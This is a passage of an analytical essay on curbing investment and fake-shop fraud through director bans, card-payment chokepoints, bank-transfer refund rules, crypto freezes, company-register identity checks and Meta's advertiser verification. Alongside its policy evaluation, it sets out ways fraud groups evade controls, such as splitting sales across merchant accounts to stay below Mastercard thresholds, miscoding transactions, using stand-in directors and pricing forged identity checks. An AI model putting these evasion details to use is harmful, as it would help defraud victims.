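Britain has proposed faster bans instead of a new phoenix offence. Under plans published in March 2026, a court that wound up a company in the public interest would also have to ban its directors for five years, starting 21 days later. If that rule had applied in the summer of 2024, and investigators had already proved that Irvin was running the Atherton firms, his ban could have begun about two years earlier. *UK Corporate Civil Enforcement* (2026), a generally cautious review by the law firm Freshfields, calls the change sensible.

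The rule would work quickly but apply to few companies. If each of last year's 52 companies had two directors, it would have produced 104 bans. It also would not solve the problem of stand-in directors, because investigators could automatically name only the people on the register and would still need evidence against anyone behind them.

A second proposal would let courts ban a director after a single conviction for ignoring an HMRC demand for a security, a deposit against future tax. In an anonymised example from the consultation, three directors were convicted of this offence, but the court had no power to ban them. Shortly after the criminal investigation began, two of them had set up a second company with a very similar name. Both companies were still trading and together owed £240,000. A ban at the time of conviction would have come before either company had closed, though Aldridge's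 case suggests that someone would have to check that the directors obeyed it.

The most disputed proposal would let the government, rather than the courts, decide whether to ban a director. The Insolvency Service would act on the minister's behalf, and directors could appeal to a tribunal. This should save time and money. Freshfields objects that the agency would both bring cases and decide them, even with separate teams, and that directors would have to take action to clear their names. It also warns that a related plan to restrict directors after several company failures could punish specialists who join failing companies to close them in an orderly way.

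None of this has become law. According to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms* page, the consultation received 37 responses and the government will reply in spring 2027.

In the meantime, the government has given the Insolvency Service £25 million over five years for an extra team of 50 to investigate abusive phoenixing. The agency opened 146 investigations between April and late September 2026 and was about to start another 87. It is using AI to combine evidence held by different public bodies and targeting companies that are still trading, which could remove part of the delay.

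At £5 million a year, the team would pay for itself by preventing only about 0.6% of HMRC's estimated annual losses. One well-timed case against a supplier like Atherton might prevent that much. But the agency's head of investigations, Dave Magrath, has said that enforcement will not be enough without wider reforms.

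## Cutting off the payments

A bank can close a fraudster's account in days, often without knowing who is behind it, whereas banning a director takes months or years and requires proof of who ran the company. A group that can't collect money has no reason to put up another website, so payment accounts are an obvious target. How well this works depends on how victims pay. Fraudsters can be slow to replace an account that takes cards, but they can usually replace one that receives bank transfers more easily, and a new cryptocurrency wallet is free.

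### How a card payment reaches a seller

Suppose a new customer pays Corvane a first deposit of $250 by card. Corvane sends the card details and the amount to its acquiring bank. The acquiring bank forwards them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank checks that the money is there and looks for signs of risk in details such as the acquiring bank's country and the code for the seller's type of business. If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside, and the two banks settle about a day later.

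The customer can dispute the payment many months later. If Corvane has disappeared by then, its acquiring bank has to cover the refund and the fees, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012), a study of card payments for goods advertised through spam. Acquiring banks therefore vet sellers before accepting them, and many refuse risky trades altogether. Companies that serve risky sellers may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly withhold 10% of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and may keep it if the seller turns out to be a criminal.

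If a bank withholds 10% of a seller's takings for 180 days, a seller that takes $100,000 a month will have about $60,000 at stake after six months. For the drug and software sellers that McCoy and colleagues studied, the sum was often over $1 million. A group that changes accounts often risks much less. If a Corvane front took $50 an hour for five weeks, the bank would be holding only $4,200 when the front closed.

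The delay may hurt such a group more, because finding a new bank can take weeks. In the break-even model, suppose a website and merchant account together cost $1,020 and earn $50 an hour, and replacing them takes three weeks. A group with running costs of $30 an hour needs the account to last 34 days to break even, while a group with running costs of $5 an hour needs it to last just over three days.

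Some sellers avoid the vetting by using another business's account, a practice called transaction laundering. A company may process a stranger's payments through its own account for a fee, or a crooked sales agent may open accounts for shell companies and sell access to them. The acquiring bank thinks it is serving a cosmetics shop, for example, when it is processing payments for a fake broker.

### Three banks behind most spam

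The case for targeting acquiring banks gained support in 2011, when Levchenko and colleagues traced how spammers made money. According to the blogger acolyer in *Click Trajectories*, they examined nearly a billion web addresses from spam and bought some of the drugs, software and imitation luxury goods on offer. They traced 76 purchases to 13 acquiring banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

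Sellers could replace a domain or web host quickly and cheaply, but switching to a new bank took much longer and cost much more in fees. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that Western issuing banks refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks that served these sellers. A few test purchases would keep the blacklist of acquiring banks current, and the issuing banks could update it faster than sellers could find new acquirers.

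However, the 95% is a share of advertised goods, not of sales, and it partly reflects how few large sellers there were. Most purchases of herbal products and imitation goods went through one bank in St Kitts because one business, ZedCash, dominated that market. Banks other than the three identified might also have been willing to handle the payments, so a seller that lost its bank might have found another.

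### What sellers did after a complaint

McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2011 study, tested this over two years. They tried to buy from 40 sales programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. Each programme supplied the goods, handled the payments, and paid independent spammers a commission of around 40% to bring in customers. The researchers attempted 676 orders, and 429 succeeded. Card issuers then told them which bank and merchant account had received each payment.

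The successful orders went through 30 banks, five of which appeared only briefly. In February 2011, six programmes, including most of the biggest drug sellers, moved from one bank in Azerbaijan to another at the same time. McCoy and colleagues took this as a sign that the programmes shared a payment provider. If so, that provider may have been a better target than either bank.

From November 2011, some brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. The networks identified the acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained records of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account named in them was out of use within 30 days.

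They then looked at the next purchase from the same programme after an account dropped out of use, and compared accounts that had drawn complaints with those that had not:

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a new bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
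| No purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Total accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Across both trades, 69% of next purchases after a complaint went through a new bank, compared with 45% when there was no complaint. Complaints seem to have driven sellers away from their banks, and the sellers lost sales and probably the withheld revenue. But complaints made little difference to whether sellers could take cards at all, since no further purchase succeeded in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without.

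That average may hide a difference between the trades. Failures were more common after complaints for software, but less common for drugs. But the numbers are small. If two of the six software failures had been successes, the software failure rate would have been 25% instead of 38%.

A failed purchase is also hard to interpret, because some sellers had learned to recognise undercover buyers and refuse their orders. The researchers had little time to see whether sellers recovered if their accounts disappeared near the end of the study. The comparison group is imperfect too, because some of its accounts may have drawn complaints the researchers didn't know about.

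### Why persistence mattered

The better evidence for the software campaign is what sellers told one another. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later that every software programme had closed. At least two kept going, but McCoy and colleagues also describe the trade as decimated.

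They attribute this to the campaign's thoroughness. One large software company complained about every programme and then pursued each new account that a programme opened. If a brand owner complains about one seller in five, a bank that specialises in risky customers can pay the occasional fine out of its fees from the other four, but if every such seller draws a complaint within weeks, none is worth accepting. Drug sellers were more numerous, more profitable and better organised, and complaints covered a smaller share of them.

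At about the same time, an unrelated Baltic banking crisis caught up Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had handled most software payments. Some of the scramble for new accounts would therefore have happened even if no one had complained.

The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- **They screened buyers.** Fourteen drug programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for identity documents. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders went through after his programme began asking for photo ID.
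- **They dropped the complaining brand.** Two software programmes removed the products of the company behind the complaints and kept their banks, because only a brand's owner could complain about it.
- **They disguised their business.** Nearly 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code in 2010. In the last two months of the study, about 70% were labelled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.
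- **They tried other payment methods.** Software sellers offered PayPal and Bitcoin, without much success.

Most of these responses cost the sellers money or made their accounts easier to close. Miscoding transactions breaks the card networks' rules whatever the seller sells, so a bank can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

A test purchase costs the investigator a few tens of dollars, so this is one of the few kinds of enforcement that can be cheaper than what it destroys. But somebody has to make the purchases. The software company had a strong reason to keep making them, while no brand owner is pursuing Corvane.

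### Fake shops and the current card rules

Groups that run fake online shops now use the same disguises against banks. When a group applies for a merchant account, it gives the acquiring bank the address of a harmless-looking website, then takes victims' payments on other sites. Recorded Future notes that the bank's checks rely on the applicant naming the right site. In one subscription scam, the site linked to the merchant account showed the full terms of the recurring charge, while the sites that victims saw hid them. This probably made it harder for victims to win disputes.

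Payment facilitators, which operate between sellers and banks, add to the problem. A facilitator holds an agreement with an acquiring bank and signs up smaller sellers under it. Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) describes recent large scams in which individual sellers under a facilitator each ran hundreds of websites, and recommends a maximum of three websites per seller.

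Mastercard has since tightened its rules, and Payments Dive reports that the changes took effect in July 2026. Acquiring banks and facilitators must now investigate a seller within 72 hours of certain warning signs. If they conclude that the seller is running a scam, they must immediately stop its Mastercard payments and must also add it to MATCH, a database of terminated merchants that other acquirers check before accepting a customer.

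The warning signs are strictest for new merchants, defined as those with less than six months of Mastercard payments and more than 500 such payments a month. According to Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*, these merchants must be investigated if refunds and disputes together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days, or if two issuing banks each report a payment that a scammer tricked the cardholder into making. For merchants of any age, the triggers include an alert from a monitoring company and a sharp drop in the share of payments that issuing banks approve.

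A group that opens a fresh account under a new company counts as new again and still faces the stricter tests, but it might avoid them by splitting its sales across several accounts. A fake shop with ten accounts, each taking 400 orders of $50 a month, would collect $200,000 a month without any account reaching 500 payments. Corvane might not even need to split its sales. If it earned $50 an hour in deposits of $250, it would process about 144 payments a month, or 14 every three days. The test for falling approval rates applies only above 25 purchases in three days, so Corvane would avoid that test too.

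Visa's limits leave a similar gap. Visa (2025) capped fraud reports and disputes at 1.5% from April 2026 in its main regions, but only for merchants with at least 1,500 such reports and disputes. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* reports that Visa has since changed the calculation and raised the thresholds.

The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the 30 days that accounts could last after a complaint in 2011. But the 72 hours start at the warning sign, and a fake shop's customers may wait weeks for a parcel before they complain. Many never complain, because the sums are often below $100. Earlier detection could therefore help more than a faster investigation. *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026) describes a Mastercard tool piloted with one issuing bank. The tool flagged about 80% of the merchants the bank had identified as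 risky, many of them up to 90 days before the bank first raised concerns. The 80% is hard to judge because the article doesn't give the number of honest merchants the tool flagged.

### Bank transfers and money mules

Corvane's callers steer large deposits away from cards. If a customer sends a bank transfer, no acquiring bank vets Corvane, and the money can arrive within seconds. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, because the victim approves the payment. The Payments Association (2026), a trade body, cites official European figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent transfers.

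The receiving account usually belongs to a money mule. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) uses Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in 2024. About 28% of the money these accounts received was gone within 15 minutes, and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day.

Mule accounts are a weaker chokepoint than merchant accounts, because almost anyone with a bank account can supply one. About 60% of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and 20% were more than five years old. The owners presumably opened most of them for ordinary use, then later sold them, lent them or were tricked into sharing them. When a bank closes one, the fraud group loses whatever money is still inside and has to pay a fee to find another mule.

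Still, mules are often the part of a fraud that national authorities can reach. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) cites an estimate that two-thirds of fraud schemes aimed at the British public originate overseas. A British bank can freeze a mule's account in Leeds even if it can't do much about the caller in Cambodia.

Payee-name checks make mule accounts harder to use, because a customer who tries to pay "Corvane Markets" gets a warning that the account is in another name. Britain's largest banking groups have offered these checks since 2020. Fraudsters can get around them by telling the customer to expect the name of a "payment agent", or by using a company account whose name matches the story.

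Banks can also delay a suspicious payment, which gives them time to phone the customer. This works well against scams that frighten people into acting at once, such as a fake call from a bank's security team, because the victim may see through the scam within a few hours. A delay helps Corvane's customers less, because they still believe in their investment the next day. One claims company's data on 594 cases suggest that victims of investment fraud take an average of 18 months to report it.

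### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending firm normally has five working days to pay and can then recover half from the firm that received the money. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was seriously careless, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made them less able to protect themselves.

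The 50% share is the most important change for fraud groups. Before the rule, a firm that let mules open accounts generally paid nothing when those accounts received stolen money. Now it is liable in much the same way as an acquiring bank, so it has a reason to check its own customers more carefully.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation compares scams in the first year of the rule with those from April to December 2023, dating each scam by the day the victim paid. Losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower under the rule, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month.

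Frontier Economics argues that the rule caused at least part of the fall, because the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by between 52% and 94%, while the five that received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some not at all. This pattern is consistent with liability changing firms' behaviour, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to look more normal in the next, even if nothing has changed. Payee-name checks also expanded in October 2023 and October 2024, and may have helped some of the same firms.

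Interviews with the firms strengthen the argument. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme said the rule led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. It then began to hold risky payments and monitor incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. Another firm, which had already been refunding victims, said it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time without the rule.

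The evaluation can't show whether the rule reduced investment fraud such as Corvane's. To keep the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, and most investment scams take longer than that to be discovered.

Refunds don't take any money from the fraudsters. PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases over the first 18 months, or £316 million. On a broader measure that includes ineligible losses, the share rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. But sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims from the accounts that received the money. The rest of the refunds came from the firms' own money, and the fraudsters and their mules presumably kept most of what they had stolen.

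Some fraud also moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase equals more than half of the £73 million fall. Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the increase was displacement, but most of its interviewees thought that fraudsters were changing their methods.

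Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also excludes, rose from about £59 million to £153 million. We shouldn't subtract this increase from the fall as well, because many of these payments are already in the Faster Payments figures. Scam payments to exchanges had also been growing since early 2023, before the PSR settled the details of the rule.

### Cryptocurrency freezes and sanctions

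When Corvane asks for cryptocurrency, the customer usually opens an account at a legitimate exchange, buys coins and sends them to an address that the caller supplies. Nobody vets the owner of an address, and software can generate thousands of them at no cost. These payments have no equivalent of an acquiring bank, and no one can reverse them.

The main exception is stablecoins, tokens that their issuers aim to keep worth one dollar. Scammers like them because their value doesn't swing, but the issuer can freeze the tokens at any address. In November 2023, Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, froze about $225 million in wallets linked to a romance-scam network in Southeast Asia. Bitcoin has no issuer, so investigators can stop it only when it reaches an exchange or another company that will obey an order.

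A freeze can take a group's savings as well as its current income, which closing a website never does. However, $225 million is only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Speed matters, as it does with mules, because a group that expects a freeze can swap its stablecoins for another token within minutes. Announcements of freezes usually give the sum frozen but not how long the group stayed out of business, so it isn't clear whether freezes do more than make laundering more expensive.

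Sanctions work less directly. Many foreign exchanges comply with American sanctions because they want access to American banks. But a sanctioned group may be able to hide who it is, and FUNNULL kept buying domains through American registrars. A laundering service may have more trouble hiding, because its customers need to be able to find it.

The largest laundering markets have proved hard to close. In May 2025, the US Treasury said that Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. That October, it cut the group off from the American banking system. Telegram had already shut the channels of Huione's marketplace, where launderers advertised to scammers, but many of the sellers moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival that Huione partly owned.

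Telegram also shut the channels of Xinbi Guarantee that May, but the market still existed when American authorities acted against it in September 2026. These markets provide trust between criminals and, like booters, depend on their reputations, so repeated closures may weaken them. So far, though, their customers seem to have followed them or moved to competitors more readily than booter customers did.

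### What tighter controls cost everyone else

Scams are a tiny share of all payments, so even an accurate check stops far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. People and businesses sent 5.09 billion Faster Payments in 2024, or about 424 million a month. With 34,700 scam payments a month, roughly one payment in 12,000 is a scam. A check that caught half the scams and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate payments would stop about 17,000 scams and 424,000 legitimate payments a month, or about 24 legitimate payments for every scam.

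A phone call that clears an honest payment in ten minutes is a small nuisance, but a two-day hold on a house deposit could lose someone the house. Frontier Economics found that the extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that Faster Payments kept growing. It found little evidence of wider harm, but it didn't count the honest payments that firms blocked.

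Losing an account is worse than a delayed payment. Some mules are victims, such as people whose online partner asked them to pass on money. For a small business, a wrongful entry in MATCH could make it very hard to find another acquiring bank. Mastercard's 5% test will also catch many honest newcomers, since online clothes shops often refund far more than 5% of orders. The test leads only to an investigation, but the acquirer has just three days to tell a generous returns policy from a scam. It also risks trouble with Mastercard if it wrongly clears a scammer.

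The British rule also costs firms an estimated £44–56 million a year in fraud controls, claims handling and reporting. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a gain of £17–29 million. If we add a likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report, and attribute the whole rise in international losses to the rule, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but the case for the rule on cost grounds then depends on an increase in fraud that nobody can observe.

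Tighter controls at large banks can also push mules towards firms with weaker ones. Westmore and Owen cite PSR figures for 2023 in which a group of smaller firms handled about 8% of Faster Payments but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. A payment to one of these firms was therefore about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment to a large bank. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the PSR chose these firms for receiving a lot of fraud. Lloyds, which competes with them, also funded the research. But Lloyds' own data show a similar pattern, with a single firm receiving 20% of the money that mules sent on by Faster Payments.

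Shared liability is a sensible answer to this displacement because it makes the weakest firms pay for the mules they attract. The large falls at the worst-performing firms suggest it has helped. But mules can also move money without bank transfers. At Lloyds, 18% of mule money left through debit cards, including payments to money-transfer services and cryptocurrency exchanges, and another 10% left as cash. Specialists expected card use to grow as banks tightened their checks on transfers.

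The rule also leaves out the companies through which fraudsters first reach victims. Only banks and payment firms have to pay refunds, although about 70% of these frauds in Britain in 2024 began on online platforms and another 16% began with a call or text. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees objected that this gives platforms and telephone companies too little reason to act. The PSR (2026) planned to begin a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to its policy.

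## Checking identity before a front can open

Banks have long had to check who their customers are. But until recently, anyone could register a British company under an invented name, and Facebook sold adverts to people who had given little more than an email address. Some governments now require proof of identity first, so that each front can be traced to a person, who should be harder to replace than a website.

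Suppose the Corvane group needs a verified director for each company it registers, and a willing stand-in costs $1,000. One stand-in could front forty companies for $25 per company, but an investigator who discovered one company could find the other 39 and stop the stand-in from opening more. Using a different stand-in for each company would avoid this but cost $40,000. The group can keep its costs low or spread its risk, but it can't easily do both. He and Loh make a similar argument about cash-out accounts.

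Checking identity before a front can open works only if somebody proves who the applicant is, links everything that person opens, and refuses people already known for fraud. Matching a face to a passport doesn't reveal the applicant's 39 other companies, and finding those companies doesn't help unless somebody closes them. Facebook's owner, Meta, has sometimes identified offenders and kept them anyway. According to internal documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked.

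| System | Proof of identity | Linking | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British company register | Compulsory for directors and controlling owners | One code per person for all roles | Access to a national fraud database since September 2026 |
| Australian director ID | Compulsory for directors | One number for life | Depends on someone banning the director |
| Domain registrars | Often just a working email address or phone number | Within one registrar, if it looks | Up to each registrar |
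| Meta's adverts | Compulsory in a few places, including Taiwan | No shared system with other platforms | Some advertisers stayed after hundreds of strikes |

### Companies House after one year

Since 18 November 2025, nobody has been able to register a British company until its directors have verified their identities, and new directors of existing companies must verify theirs too. People who own or control a company must also verify, but they have until 14 days after it is registered. Existing directors had to verify by the time their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, so the last deadline was 17 November 2026.

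Each person proves their identity once, through the government's GOV.UK One Login or an authorised agent, and receives a personal code to use for every company they run or control. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) describes this as a way to link a person's identity to their appointments. Liang (2026), in *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*, reports that the registrar joined the database later, in September. That could help it spot known fraudsters and refuse their applications, although membership doesn't show how many it has turned down.

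By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the identity-check requirements and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). The register has about 4.9 million live companies, so nearly 600,000 had not complied a week before the phase-in ended. A week later, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) put compliance at around 90%. The 12 million figure counts appointments, and one person may hold several. Companies House had expected to verify 6–7 million people.

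According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, and 183,000 controlling owners were in default in May. Under its policy (Companies House, 2025), the agency is likely to treat a case as serious after three or more offences in five years, and it prioritises cases involving forged identity documents.

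The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions reached court in September 2026. Its announcement, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), names three directors, who were fined £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. The other two had verified before the hearing, and the announcement doesn't accuse any of the three of fraud. Fines like these may persuade ordinary directors to verify their identities. But Spotlight on Corruption puts the maximum fine at £2,000, which a front earning £50 an hour would earn in 40 hours.

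For a group like Corvane, the check before registration matters far more than later fines. A front that lasts five weeks will never file an annual confirmation statement. It could also name a fictitious controlling owner and operate for two of those weeks before that person's identity check was due.

### Whether false registrations have fallen

New company registrations fell soon after the identity rules began. City AM's *New Companies House ID rule triggers 30 per cent slump in registrations* reports 18,199 registrations in the week before the rules began and fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas. Graham Barrow, an expert on corporate filings, thought the law was having an effect, though he saw abusers changing their tactics.

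Most of that fall was temporary. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) records 204,612 new companies in the first quarter, or about 15,900 a week, only 3% fewer than a year earlier. Some people had probably rushed to register before the rules began, and the run-up to Christmas may be quiet anyway. A rise in registration fees on 1 February could account for some of the remaining 3%.

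A small fall in total registrations doesn't rule out a useful effect. If 10% of new companies used to be false and the checks stopped half of them, registrations would fall by only 5%, and an increase in honest ones could easily offset that.

Closures are also hard to interpret. Between 18 November 2025 and the end of March 2026, Companies House received 139,000 applications to strike off a company, about 27,000 (24%) more than in the same period a year earlier. Some may have come from fraudsters abandoning companies they could no longer defend, but honest owners also had a new reason to close unused companies.

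In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, Shareflo, which sells share-management software, tried to find directors who can't prove who they are. It started with 52,397 companies whose confirmation statements were well overdue on 1 September 2026 but not a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 had filed. Another 5,321 were still late, although all their directors had verified their identities elsewhere. That left 33,675 companies with at least one director who showed no sign of having verified.

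Shareflo accepts that this doesn't prove any individual company fraudulent. About a quarter of the original group caught up within 18 days, so many of the rest may just be slow, and others may have stopped trading. The remaining 33,675 are also only about 1% of the more than 3 million active companies Shareflo examined, whereas Companies House once estimated that 5–20% of companies were fraudulent. If that estimate was roughly right, most of the fraudulent companies have closed, were outside Shareflo's sample, or have directors who can pass the check.

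Companies House also reports that in the year to March 2026 it made 231 referrals or intelligence reports to the Insolvency Service. These led to 19 investigations, and courts wound up five of the live companies it had referred. In a February 2026 survey, 84% of businesses thought the reforms would help reduce fraud, but neither the survey nor the enforcement figures measure how much fraud there was.

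A better test would take random samples of companies registered before and after November 2025, follow each for a year, and count those that used a stolen name or took money from victims. The National Audit Office may get closer to an answer with the study described in its *Reforms to Companies House*, which will look at whether the changes are making the register more reliable and helping to tackle economic crime.

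### Authorised agents

People can verify their identity directly with the government or through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant, solicitor or company formation agent. A British body supervises each provider for compliance with money laundering rules. By the end of March 2026, these providers had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of those with personal codes.

This helps people who struggle with the online service, but the applicant may be paying the person who decides whether they pass. An agent can approve a false identity through dishonesty or carelessness. Before the service opened, Companies House's *Authorised corporate service providers* (2024) explained that an agent's staff may carry out checks without having verified their own identities. In ICAEW's *ACSP and ID verification*, the accountancy body's head of anti-money laundering advises agents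 to ask why a client has come to them, since people who want to hide their identity may try to exploit the system. Companies House now lists complicit agents and front directors among the common forms of abuse.

By the end of March, Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed 56, roughly 1% of the more than 10,000 agents reported in Elemental's *Companies House Begins Suspending ACSPs & Why Law Firms Are Sitting Out*. That share is a poor guide to how many false identities got through, since a single bad agent could have approved hundreds. Elemental, itself an agent that sells its services to law firms, also found that only 32 of the 884 agents on the public list were supervised by a legal regulator, which it attributes to lawyers' caution about liability.

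Linking companies to the suppliers that helped register them should make a corrupt supplier a good target, because one investigation can lead to many possible fronts. One investigation found that three connected firms had helped register more than 11,000 British companies, mainly for clients in China, without any money-laundering checks. The High Court closed the three firms, and more than half of the companies they helped register have faced enforcement action.

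But those firms operated entirely outside supervision, so better policing of authorised agents would not have stopped them. Companies House plans to let only authorised agents file on behalf of clients. Elemental had expected this restriction to start in spring 2026, but Companies House's *Authorised Corporate Service Providers* gives November 2026 as the earliest date.

### Australian directors and domain buyers

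Australia introduced a similar check in November 2021. A director proves their identity once and receives a 15-digit director identification number, which they keep for life even if they change their name or move abroad. The number should make it easier to spot someone who leaves one failed company and appears at another. Its effect on phoenixing is hard to isolate because, the year before, Australia had made it an offence to strip assets from a failing company. Like the British code, the number identifies the person on the register, who may be a stand-in.

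Domain buyers usually face a much weaker check. ICANN's contracts require registrars to confirm that a buyer's email address or phone number works, and a fraud group can create a new email address in a minute. Registrars learn almost nothing from this check about who the buyer is, so they may not recognise even a sanctioned customer such as FUNNULL.

Registrars that restrict who can buy tend to attract less abuse, but a rule about where buyers live doesn't verify their identity. Even a registrar that checked passports would see only its own sales, so the Corvane group could use the same passport at two registrars unless the registrars shared records.

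### Taiwan's advertiser checks

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Taiwan, where Meta measured what happened when checks became compulsory. Reuters obtained Meta's internal documents, and Carrier Management (2025) republished the Reuters report.

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify people advertising financial products. Regulators thought Meta was slow to comply, and in 2024 they extended the rule to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that the fine would be $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's rules against false advertising or banned products.

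In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29% in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that over about a year, investment scam adverts fell by 96% and impersonation adverts by 94%.

Both results could be right. Meta's 29% figure is for verification and covers scam adverts in general. The ministry's figures cover two types of scam over a period when Taiwan also scanned adverts with its own AI system, opened a reporting site and fined Meta about $590,000. They therefore show what a whole programme may achieve, and Meta's figure is the better guide to identity checks. Meta also says that user reports of scams halved worldwide in a year. Even if Taiwan's investment scam adverts would have halved anyway, a 96% fall would leave them 92% below the expected level.

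The ministry's counting method also matters, but Reuters doesn't explain it. In Japan, Meta learned that officials were judging it by keyword searches of its public advert library. Staff ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, until almost none appeared. Meta says this was a genuine clean-up, because it removed the adverts from its platforms as well as the library. But a regulator who relies on such searches could see scams almost disappear while users still saw the ones that the keywords missed.

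Many of the blocked adverts moved abroad. Suppose a scammer has $5,000 to spend across five countries, including Taiwan. If Taiwan blocks the adverts, Meta's system can spend $1,250 instead of $1,000 in each of the other four. The scammer reaches as many people as before, and Meta loses no income. Meta found this kind of shift in its experiments, and staff wrote that the harm would move along with the revenue.

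This is much better evidence of displacement than most enforcement produces, because Meta could see the same adverts reaching different users. The documents don't give the share that moved, so we can't subtract it from the 29%. They also don't show how many people abroad lost money.

Meta's staff concluded that identity checks would move scams to places without them unless the company enforced the checks everywhere. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had reached more than 90%. An internal Meta review that year found it easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google, but the document gives no reason, so verification may be only part of the explanation.

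Meta has since moved in the same direction. In November 2026, a Meta policy director said the company had verified half of its advertisers and was aiming for 90%, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). A year earlier, Meta had said that 70% of its revenue came from verified advertisers. A few large advertisers can account for much of the revenue, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that verification declined. Small and new accounts matter more for fraud. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products.

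The European Union may push Meta to go further. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the European Commission concluded in preliminary findings that Meta had done too little about scam adverts, and called for better advertiser verification. The fine could reach 6% of turnover, according to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (Markovic, 2026). A rule covering the whole EU would leave scammers fewer places to send blocked adverts than Taiwan's did, but they could still change platform. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes a nonprofit's campaign for compulsory checks. The nonprofit complains that platforms have no common standard and that scammers move between them.

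### Stolen and AI-made identities

A remote identity check usually compares the photograph on a document with a live picture or video of the applicant. Software then looks for signs that the document is forged or that the face isn't that of a live person in front of the camera. An impostor can hold a fake up to the camera or, with more skill, feed generated video into the app as though it came from the camera. The chip in a modern passport is harder to fake because the issuing country digitally signs the data on it. An AI-made picture of a passport lacks this signature but may still pass a check that uses only images.

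If each attempt costs a dollars and passes with probability p, the average cost of one accepted identity is:

a/p

At $50 an attempt and a 5% pass rate, the group pays $1,000 for each identity that passes. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $5 and doubles the pass rate, the group pays only $50, and the check adds little to the cost of a front. The system can restore the higher price by limiting repeated attempts or improving detection, so the pass rate matters as much as the price of the forgery.

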